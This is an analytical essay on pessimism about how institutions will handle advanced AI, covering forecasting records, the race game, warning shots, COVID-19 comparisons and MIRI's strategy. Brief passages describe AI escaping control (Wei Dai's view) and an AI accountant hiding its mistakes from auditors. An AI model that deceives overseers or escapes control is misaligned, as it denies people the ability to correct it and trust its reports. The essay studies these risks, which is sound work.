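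The forecast is even weaker evidence that Yudkowsky can beat experts. He gave the gold medal about a 16% chance, so he did not predict it either. Another commenter believed most people working on deep learning would have given a higher probability. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more contrarian position.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI's abilities increase very abruptly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought it would reveal little about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, and the two had trouble finding bets on those. For example, Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double within a four-year period before AI ended the world, but he could win a bet on this only when that end was close.

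### The forecasting tournament

A much larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. They made their forecasts between June and October and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

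By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how likely each group had considered the eventual results on four tests of AI.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
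| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Yudkowsky's 16% for the olympiad was higher than either group's figure, even though the participants made their forecasts at least six months later. On this question he did better than both Christiano and a panel of experts.

Expecting rapid change did not make forecasts about climate technology more accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

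The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether tournament participants who forecast the near future well had different views about the long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each risk, so the pessimists can't cite the olympiad result as a reason to trust their probability of doom. The finding isn't evidence against them either, since answering questions about hydrogen prices may require different skills from judging the chance of extinction.

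The results somewhat support epistemic modesty. Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did the most alongside Yudkowsky to spread concern about AI, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts who will repeatedly forecast AI progress, so that researchers can track how their views change.

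### Forecasts about institutions

Someone who foresaw the gold medal could still believe that governments will handle AI well. To test civilizational inadequacy, pessimists would have to predict what hospitals, regulators or companies will do about a known problem, and few of their scored forecasts do this. Yudkowsky made a forecast of this kind in his 1999 essay, where he wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of nanotechnology, but nobody can score it because the technology never arrived.

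Yudkowsky's book comes closer to a forecast when it discusses the infants fed on soybean oil. The FDA approved Omegaven soon after he had advised that a large study would not fix the problem. This counts against his judgement of the FDA, though he gave no probability or date. *Living in an Inadequate World* advises readers to test their sense of which fields are failing, but Yudkowsky's own checks there, such as those involving a migraine and dandruff, are too few to show how often he is wrong.

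The tournament's question about capturing carbon dioxide is partly about institutions, because the amount captured depends on what governments and investors will pay for. Both groups expected society to capture far more than it did, and a pessimist would have predicted that shortfall. But the machines may have stayed too expensive, and declining to buy a remedy that costs more than it is worth does not make a society inadequate.

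Forecasts that institutions will fail to act are also easy to get right. If a legislature passes 5 of every 100 proposals, someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything about the legislators' incentives. One commenter on Garfinkel's review understood Yudkowsky to expect that nobody would, for instance, pay the relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week studying his arguments. Nearly everyone would have predicted that. In the tournament, too, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

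A pessimist would gain more credit by predicting which proposals will pass, or by giving particular measures lower probabilities than other forecasters do. If an optimist gives each of ten AI safety laws a 40% chance of passing by a certain date, and a pessimist gives each a 10% chance, the optimist expects four to pass and the pessimist expects one. Even one batch of such forecasts would be better evidence about inadequacy than any number of forecasts about mathematics.

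### Which contrarians people remember

The forecasts people discuss are not a fair sample of the pessimists' forecasts. Admirers remember this community's early warnings about COVID-19, while Garfinkel looked for mistakes. To judge those warnings fairly, you would also need to know how often the same people raised the alarm about diseases that never spread.

Institutions can make an outsider's record look better than it is by rejecting the outsider's worst ideas before they can fail. A reader of Yudkowsky's book gave an example. Suppose you propose 50 policies, the government adopts 10, and 8 of those work well. You seem to be right 80% of the time. But perhaps the government ignored 30 of the others because any expert, including the ones you criticised, could see they were bad. Even if the remaining 10 would all have worked, only 18 of your 50 ideas were good, or 36%.

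Garfinkel also points out that pioneers, the first people to take a danger seriously, may have noticed something that others missed, or may just need less evidence to be convinced. If the danger turns out to be real, both kinds of people look equally far-sighted. He still thinks pioneers' views usually deserve some extra weight, since they have had more time to think about the subject. But he suspects that people who study AI risk for years are more likely than others to have been worried from the start, in which case the average opinion among them may be too gloomy.

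Comparing Yudkowsky's known misses with his critics' lack of recorded misses would unfairly penalize him for publishing his opinions. He published them when he was about twenty, and they are still online, whereas most people's opinions from that age are lost. Many of his critics have also never made a prediction bold enough to be embarrassing if it proved wrong.

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by collecting every dated prediction from an old forum or mailing list before looking up any of the outcomes. Other people could then score them all, compare the results with those of simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change, and count the predictions about institutions separately. This would still miss predictions made only in conversation, and people may have been more willing to publish the ones they felt surest about.

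## Why pessimists expected AI to be handled badly

Pessimists have made few testable forecasts about institutions, so their case about AI rests mainly on arguments and historical comparisons. Luke Muehlhauser began collecting both in 2013. He asked whether the world's elites (its most powerful decision-makers) would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by people worried about safety.

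He set out a hopeful argument whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman. AI will probably show signs of its power before it becomes dangerous, because performance in fields such as vision and speech has mostly improved smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will probably take safety measures, if only to protect themselves. Those measures will probably be enough, partly because early AI systems could help solve the remaining safety problems.

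Muehlhauser doubted every step of the argument that elites would handle AI well. He saw more than a 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably fall short. Even mild doubts are enough to support his answer of "probably not". If the three steps have chances of 90%, 70% and 60%, the chance that all of them hold is only 38%. But things could also go well in other ways, for example if alignment turns out to be so easy that ordinary product testing takes care of it.

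### Looking for similar cases

MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled problems comparable to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that a good comparison should share with AGI. AGI may become a threat at an unpredictable time, when the world has little experience with it. Handling it well may require difficult global coordination and a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to prevent a disaster, and a disaster would be global.

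Muehlhauser had listed climate change among his reasons for concern, but Sinick found it a poor match for AI. Climate change mostly harms people in poor countries, so policy-makers have much less at stake personally. Global coordination eradicated smallpox in 1979, but that isn't a close match either, because people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it.

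The 2008 financial crisis looked more relevant. It cost Americans an estimated $13 trillion and hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Sinick thought that officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, for instance by ignoring the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could leave them to another. He called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. His evidence was thin because he relied on a single book about the crisis, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from the project.

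Sinick was still optimistic about AI. One of his reasons, quoted in *Elites and AI*, was that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. But somewhat reckless leaders could have produced the same record as careful ones. If leaders ran a 1% risk of nuclear war every ten years, they would still have a 93% chance of getting through seventy years without one. Sinick also thought that if the Cuban missile crisis had carried even a 1% risk of all-out war, the leaders' conduct was evidence against elites handling AI well. They had taken that risk, he reasoned, despite having every personal reason to avoid such a war.

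### Miller's race

The first of Yudkowsky's three causes of institutional failure is that decision-makers do not benefit from deciding well. Anna Salamon challenged this by pointing out that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. James Miller's race argument relies on the third cause, a bad Nash equilibrium. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly lowers the risk of destroying humanity, but the first country to control such an AI could shut down its rival's project.

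The numbers here are invented to illustrate the choice that Miller described in words. A controlled AI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other, while a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one hurries and 50% if both hurry. A country that hurries alone always builds AI first, and otherwise each has an even chance. If both go slowly, for example, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 20) / 2 = 54. In each cell of the table, the American payoff comes first and the Chinese payoff second.

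| | China goes slowly | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slowly** | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| **US hurries** | 70, 14 | 30, 30 |

The United States does better by hurrying whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both hurry and get 30 each, although they could have had 54 each by going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the fish farmers. Inspections and penalties would be needed to back up a promise to go slowly.

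Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions seemed "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", but did not explain why. The race depends on at least two of them, including how much each country minds coming second. If a rival's controlled AI is worth 80 to the loser instead of 20, going slowly is better whatever the other country does, so neither has a reason to race. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens once losing is worth more than about 56.

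The danger of haste matters just as much. Suppose that losing is again worth 20, but the risk of catastrophe is 50% when one country hurries and 80% when both do. Hurrying alone now brings 50, less than the 54 from going slowly together, so neither country would gain by breaking an agreement to go slowly. Both hurrying is still an equilibrium, because a country that slowed down alone would drop from 12 to 10. Leaders then mainly need to trust each other. Salamon's argument is therefore strong if leaders believe that haste is very dangerous, and much weaker if they think it adds a moderate risk. Yudkowsky's second cause, asymmetric information, matters here because someone who understands the danger has to be able to convince the leaders.

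Miller thought that private investors might fund dangerous AI because their money would be worthless anyway if it ended the world. He compared them to someone betting on a racehorse called Recursive Darkness. Her chance of winning seems too small to justify a bet, until you read that the world will end if she loses. Then you bet everything, because money will only matter if she wins. This works only if your bet does not affect whether she runs. Someone who owned the horse would keep her in the stable. But each of a thousand small investors in AI can reason that the race will go ahead without them, which puts them in the fish farmers' position too.

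Paul Christiano expected commercial incentives to help. In the scenario that Muehlhauser quotes, people can see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and governments and researchers become more concerned about safety. Companies also have a reason to keep control of their systems, because an AI accountant that invents figures is hard to sell, even if it is very capable. Christiano expected developers to get practice on slightly easier control problems, with slightly lower stakes, before they met each difficult one.

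This argument is persuasive for failures that customers notice. But an AI accountant that hid its mistakes from auditors might sell very well, because its buyers, like people shopping for used cars, would have trouble detecting hidden defects. Practice on weaker systems helps only if the stronger ones fail in similar ways.

### Why no event may settle the question

Christiano and Sinick both expected people to respond as the danger became apparent. Yudkowsky argued against this in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

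Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while checking how others react, and the others do the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He had described the same kind of bad equilibrium among AI researchers who were afraid to voice their worries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itwould serve as a fire alarm for AI, a signal that makes people agree it is time to act, because people can explain away every milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI was improving and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Experts can't supply the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years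 before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If progress depends on insights that arrive like this, researchers will feel equally far from AGI until they have nearly built it.

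Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, examined the analogy at length and argued that real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky supposed, because people often ignore them (Grace 2021). In one experiment, participants went on with their questionnaires while an alarm rang, often assuming that somebody would lead them out if it mattered. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to alarms because they have practised since childhood. If people respond mainly because of training and leadership, a society could prepare for AI without everyone becoming alarmed at once, by deciding in advance which test results should trigger which precautions and who should order them.

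Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" gave him a further reason to doubt that people would react well. It holds that a system which fails massively and obviously will not start acting sensibly after the next shock. For example, a country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to each person's bank account will not fix the problem when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. Unlike his three causes, the law is a rule for predicting from past behaviour, whatever caused it.

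The rule makes sense as a matter of probability, though "law" is too strong. If half of all governments are competent and respond properly to 80% of warnings, while the rest respond to 10%, a government you know nothing about has a 45% chance of responding to a warning. Once you have seen it ignore one, its chance of responding to the next is about 23%. That is a big drop, but it leaves room for recoveries like the one American anaesthetists made in the 1980s.

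One of the essay's minor predictions has failed. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles arguing against worrying about human extinction until very near the end. In 2023, several of them signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His main prediction, that people would never agree it was time to act, could still be right.

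### Wei Dai's two arguments

The cryptographer Wei Dai was pessimistic even about a world where AI advances steadily and efforts to control it seem to be keeping up. *Elites and AI* quotes him as writing that some AI would probably still cross a threshold of intelligence and escape control. Mainstream elites might make a last-minute attempt to slow AI down and find better methods of control, but it would probably come too late. His argument relies most on asymmetric information, since someone who knows that the current methods will fail on a more capable system has trouble proving it while they still appear to work.

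Wei Dai has also argued on LessWrong that humanity lacks the philosophical competence the task needs. If developers solved alignment completely, their AI would do whatever they asked. They could ask it to create a billion digital minds, but they ought to know first whether such minds can suffer and how much that would matter. Philosophers have debated questions like these for centuries without agreeing on answers, or even on how to recognise a good one. Nobody has a way to test a theory of value as engineers test a bridge by loading it. AI might therefore speed up technology much more than wisdom, and it could produce bad philosophical arguments that people find convincing.

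A society with perfect incentives, honest communication and no bad equilibria would still face this problem, so none of Yudkowsky's three causes explains it. Nor is it an example of civilizational inadequacy, since nobody yet has the knowledge that society would need. One reply is that people don't need to answer these questions soon if they can put off irreversible decisions, but a country in Miller's race may not be willing to wait.

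### What happened with COVID-19

The coronavirus pandemic tested both sides' expectations. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew lessons from it in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff is a gradual arrival of advanced AI. Following Christiano, she defined it as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Its supposed advantages are that people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna thought the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

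Countries had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but didn't adapt what they learned to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing while the disease spread in China, but most didn't. In March 2020, many people were still calling the threat overblown or comparing the disease to flu.

The United States failed particularly badly at testing. The national public health agency sent laboratories a faulty test in February 2020, and FDA rules kept most laboratories from using their own until the end of the month. Aaronson complained in *National disgrace* that dozens of other countries had managed this simple test. Yudkowsky's first cause fits this failure well, because people blame a regulator that allows a bad test but rarely blame it for infections that quicker approval would have prevented.

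Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised their first vaccines against it that December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Governments had ordered doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could start manufacturing early. A pessimist can argue that deliberately infecting volunteers in trials would have saved more time. Even so, governments, companies and regulators carried out a difficult task far faster than they ever had before.

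Vaccine development also had an advantage over other parts of the response, because many teams could try at once and a single success could help everyone. In a comment under Aaronson's *When events make craziness sane*, Alyssa Vance pointed out that by spring 2020 the FDA knew of 270 projects to develop tests and a database listed 736 clinical trials. If fifty teams each have an independent 10% chance of making a good vaccine, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

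### Who saw it coming

According to *Is the coronavirus the most important thing to be focusing*, a LessWrong discussion from that period, people on the forum noticed the danger much earlier than most of the world's intellectual elite. One early post gave a probability of more than 2% that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year, which a commenter noted was in line with Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A member who later reread the early posts was less impressed and rated the forum about as highly as lunch conversations with Chinese-American colleagues.

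That comparison weakens the forum's reputation, but it supports the case against institutions. If ordinary people with relatives in China could tell that something serious was happening, governments had the information too.

In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, Aaronson (2020) apologised to a friend who had written to him on 4 February and whose parents both had COVID-19 by late March. He regretted that he had been too afraid of other people's jeers to warn her properly, which is what Yudkowsky would expect of someone in the smoke-filled room.

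### Whether warning shots change policy

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that might prompt stronger precautions. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, used the pandemic to argue against relying on one in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He thought an obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to study it. This looked easier than restricting AI, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and only a few researchers and their funders wanted the work to continue. By October 2022, he wrote, they had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that people who failed at this should not expect to succeed with AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it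 and a more abstract argument that it is dangerous.

The case was harder than he suggested. Nobody had established that the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was at best an ambiguous warning about laboratory research. Biologists also disagree about which experiments a ban should cover. A commenter under *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* called reading the literature humbling and warned advocates against saying they would simply ban everything.

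American policy has also moved more than Soares's account implies. In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS after a series of laboratory accidents that killed nobody, but it lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and to suspend it at home until officials had written a new policy. Small accidents therefore led to a quick but temporary response, while the Covid pandemic took five years to lead to another. Neither response was the global ban that Soares had in mind.

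Society's limited preparation for the next pandemic supports pessimism more strongly than the dispute over laboratory research does, because nobody doubts that pandemics happen. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet society has since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or disinfect indoor air.

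According to the same article, a warning shot would have to happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people in order to work. People would also have to blame AI and respond by restraining it, and someone would need to have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic that a terrorist created with an AI's help might fail as a warning because investigators could not prove the AI's role, or because people wanted more AI afterwards to design vaccines.

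An event with an 80% chance of meeting each of seven such conditions has only a 21% chance of meeting them all. With five independent events, the chance that at least one meets them all is about 69%. Yudkowsky's law suggests that the events would not be independent, because a government that mishandled one would probably mishandle the next. But several partly successful warnings could add up, as the article acknowledges.

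Some readers of Soares's post also thought he was wrong to judge warning shots only by what governments do, since an alarming incident could persuade AI companies to adopt safety methods or researchers to work on alignment. Others pointed to successes such as the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's summary that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Companies could replace CFCs with alternatives that worked equally well, but so far advanced AI has no substitute. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent because many governments did want them, although the superpowers had the motive and the leverage to discourage smaller states from acquiring them.

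### How closely a pandemic resembles AI

Sinick's six features give a rough way to compare the pandemic with AI. The entries for 2008 follow the MIRI report.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Yes | Yes |
| Little experience with the threat | Partly, since smaller crises had happened | Partly, since smaller outbreaks had happened |
| Difficult global coordination | Mainly national | Partly, since countries could also act alone |
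| Careful work in advance | Unclear | Yes |
| Strong personal incentives for leaders | Moderate | Fairly strong |
| Global disaster | Yes, but far smaller | Yes, but far from extinction |

COVID-19 is a better comparison for AI than climate change, mainly because leaders had more at stake. They could catch the disease themselves, and voters could punish them for handling it badly, so their failures are harder to blame on indifference.

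AI could leave institutions much more time to respond than COVID-19 did. One reader replied to Krakovna that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. Two months of delay multiplies infections by more than 30,000 if they double every four days, but world output grows by only 3% in that time if it takes four years to double, as in a slow takeoff. A response that was far too slow for the virus might therefore be quick enough for AI. But many safety laws take years to pass, and AI's abilities could grow much faster than the economy.

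In a later review of her post, Krakovna noted that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that smaller AI disasters might teach institutions to react sooner. Governments still repeated some mistakes, such as banning travel after the variant was already spreading at home. In reply to a reader, she said that the pandemic had changed her overall view of AI risk only slightly.

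Countries could also succeed separately against COVID-19. Taiwan kept its deaths low in 2020 while much of Europe did not, and a government that did half of what it should have done still saved many lives. Pessimists think advanced AI will leave less room for partial success, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. A good alignment method could spread worldwide from a single laboratory, as a vaccine can, but every developer would have to use it.

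## How the pessimism shaped AI safety strategy

MIRI planned its work around the belief that society would mishandle AI. In 2013 it set out to work on alignment with its own small team. Ten years later it was asking governments to stop anyone from building AI more capable than people. Both plans also reflected its beliefs about how hard alignment is.

### Why MIRI turned to technical research

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and put most of its research effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for aligned AI. A minority of the research budget would go to strategic research, which studies how AI will develop and what people could do about it.

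MIRI's official reasons for favoring mathematical research over outreach and strategic research were practical. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun their own outreach and had more prestige. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it. Mathematicians, however, could work on a precisely stated problem without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on one draft within hours after MIRI posted it on its blog. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued this approach, leaving most outreach and strategic research to other groups.

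Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason in October 2013, when he and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilization does not seem to be handling the problem and that he doesn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission is to "just go do it". Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI, said his reasons were more varied. Like Yudkowsky, he thought nobody else would do the technical work, but he also expected it to teach MIRI about strategy and attract abler people.

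Pessimism about academics also influenced which problems MIRI worked on. One was the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that replaced itself only with programs it could prove trustworthy might therefore have to reject a successor that reasoned the same way. Yudkowsky said at the meeting that this might not be an obstacle to real AI, but he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014), he thought the institute had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to academics. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a description in plain English would be enough. If they were right, MIRI gave up some freedom to choose important problems to get help it could have had anyway.

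Yudkowsky based his low opinion on experience. He said people kept inventing ways to make AI safe without asking, as any computer security expert would, how their ideas could fail. Karnofsky answered that people often say foolish things about a subject that is not yet a field, and get much smarter about it once it gains some credibility. Yudkowsky replied that he would believe in other people's ability when he saw it. What he had seen so far did not show whether academics were unable to do the work or had never seriously tried.

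Participants at the meeting also disagreed about governments. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. He doubted that a president would still act on a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Amodei replied that President Obama had given the geneticist George Church $100 million, though Church had done more than write one letter. Yudkowsky repeated his doubt a few months later in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). He granted that a richer society with more non-profits should be better at handling strange emergencies, but asked whether anyone could see evidence that it was. MIRI was by then cutting back its outreach.

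### Differential intellectual progress

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a broader strategy, differential intellectual progress, which means advancing the knowledge that reduces risk faster than the knowledge that increases it. For AI, they wanted scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety to outpace work on capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before they could build an unsafe one. The necessary knowledge included decision theory and the theory of value as well as engineering.

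In AI safety, the order of discoveries matters more than their number, so faster progress across the board could do harm. MIRI's summary of the 2014 conversation applies this to economic growth. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that capability work is easier to divide among many researchers than safety work, so extra money speeds up capability more. Suppose alignment takes 20 years of consecutive steps whatever the budget, while AGI takes 25 years on today's budgets and 15 on doubled ones. Doubling everyone's budget would then bring AGI five years before alignment is solved, instead of five years after. Both men were much less sure of this than of their other claims about AI. Karnofsky thought that wealth makes society wiser, and pointed out that MIRI owed its existence to that wealth.

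In *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, Tomasik (2015) suggested broader ways to help, such as promoting philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and social institutions for cooperation. Yudkowsky already put some of his time into the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. He hoped its students would be better prepared for emergencies nobody had foreseen.

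Even people who trust institutions can want safety to come first, but they have to believe that it's possible to advance safety without advancing capability just as much. MIRI's leaders had doubts about that. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build AGI, so researchers might not be able to do the work in public. Yudkowsky estimated that only 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals. The rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, and much of that would also be useful to a careless developer.

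### The hope for one careful project

By 2017 Yudkowsky was looking for a project that could be trusted with such knowledge. In "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", which he drafted that year and MIRI released in 2022, he listed what it would need:

- leaders who can be trusted with a decisive technology
- the ability to keep its discoveries unpublished
- security good enough to stop others from stealing them
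- a real commitment to the common good
- staff who constantly look for ways their own system could fail
- enough money, talent and computing power

MIRI worked out its strategy in this period by reasoning backwards from a good future, and concluded that much depended on a single project. It thought humanity would need a long, stable period to decide what it wants, and would get one only if someone first removed the danger that the next AI developer would destroy the world. MIRI thought the most likely tool for this was an aligned AI of deliberately limited ability that could carry out a few scientific and engineering tasks. A careful project would have to build it first, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the conditions it had set.

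This plan could work even if governments and most companies kept behaving badly, so pessimism explains much of its appeal. The rest comes from Yudkowsky's belief that developers have to build safety in from the start. He said in 2013 that this was why he had never had much hope of showing MIRI's results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and making it safe. Steinhardt thought that more technical work on safety would let developers add it later in a project. If he was right, MIRI could help ordinary projects by publishing good methods, and finding an exceptional project would matter less.

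In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. He worried that its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also gave reasons that would make sense in any laboratory, such as saving researchers the time it takes to explain their work to outsiders and letting them think without first asking whether an idea was safe to share. Under the policy, few outsiders could judge the research or the danger of releasing it. Two years later MIRI reported that progress had been slower than hoped and that it would look for other approaches.

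### From "Death with Dignity" to a worldwide halt

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should aim to make its failure more dignified. Posting on April Fools' Day left room for doubt about how serious he was, but the argument had a practical purpose. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 then adds as much dignity as raising them from even to 2 to 1.

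The measure encourages people who would otherwise give up, because their work can score well however bad the situation is. It is a poor guide to where effort does the most good, since the first improvement raises the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by 17. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from assuming something convenient, such as an unusually easy alignment problem, and planning only for that case. Someone who makes several such assumptions is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He also warned against desperate, unethical acts, which he thought wouldn't work anyway.

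The despair came partly from MIRI's own results. By mid-2022 Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped focusing on alignment research themselves, because they expected AGI to arrive before their projects could finish. They still thought hundreds of other people should try different approaches.

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI then made policy and public communication its priorities. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think humanity should attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should enhance human intelligence first. This is an extreme form of differential intellectual progress, in which wisdom comes before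 safety research as well as before AGI. A reader asked whether people should then work directly on uploading human minds to computers instead of promoting cooperation to buy time.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They proposed a treaty that would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and have an international authority monitor computing power. To be cautious, they suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

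In the same year, MIRI's *The Problem* put the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments responded quickly and aggressively. It says AI companies aren't taking alignment seriously, but most of its argument is technical. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them, so they cannot reliably choose a system's goals or check what those goals are. Some problems may also appear only once a system is too powerful to correct. On this view, even competent governments would have to stop the technology.

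A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much estimates of survival depend on beliefs about the difficulty of alignment. Suppose people survive if alignment turns out to be easy, and otherwise only if governments halt AI. Someone who thinks alignment has a 50% chance of being easy, and gives a halt a 10% chance, should expect a 55% chance of survival. Someone who agrees about governments but thinks alignment has only a 2% chance of being easy should expect about 12%. Doubling the chance of a halt to 20% would raise the second figure only to about 22%. Pessimism about institutions lowers both estimates, but the gap between them comes from the two people's views on alignment.

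### Why ask for a treaty from governments that fail?

MIRI seems to be asking governments to do one of the hardest things they could do, after years of describing them as unable to do much easier things. These positions are consistent if every other plan looks worse. Someone who gives a treaty a 5% chance of success and a technical solution a 1% chance should usually work on the treaty, even while expecting it to fail.

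MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is more hopeful than that. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (May 2026), he says that most leaders have not yet grappled with the danger, and that many policymakers in Washington say the companies' plans sound crazy when he explains them. He thinks President Trump would take a very different view if he believed the risks were real. In Yudkowsky's terms, Bourgon blames asymmetric information more than bad incentives. If he is right, showing leaders the danger could change a lot, though Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" implies that such a change is unlikely.

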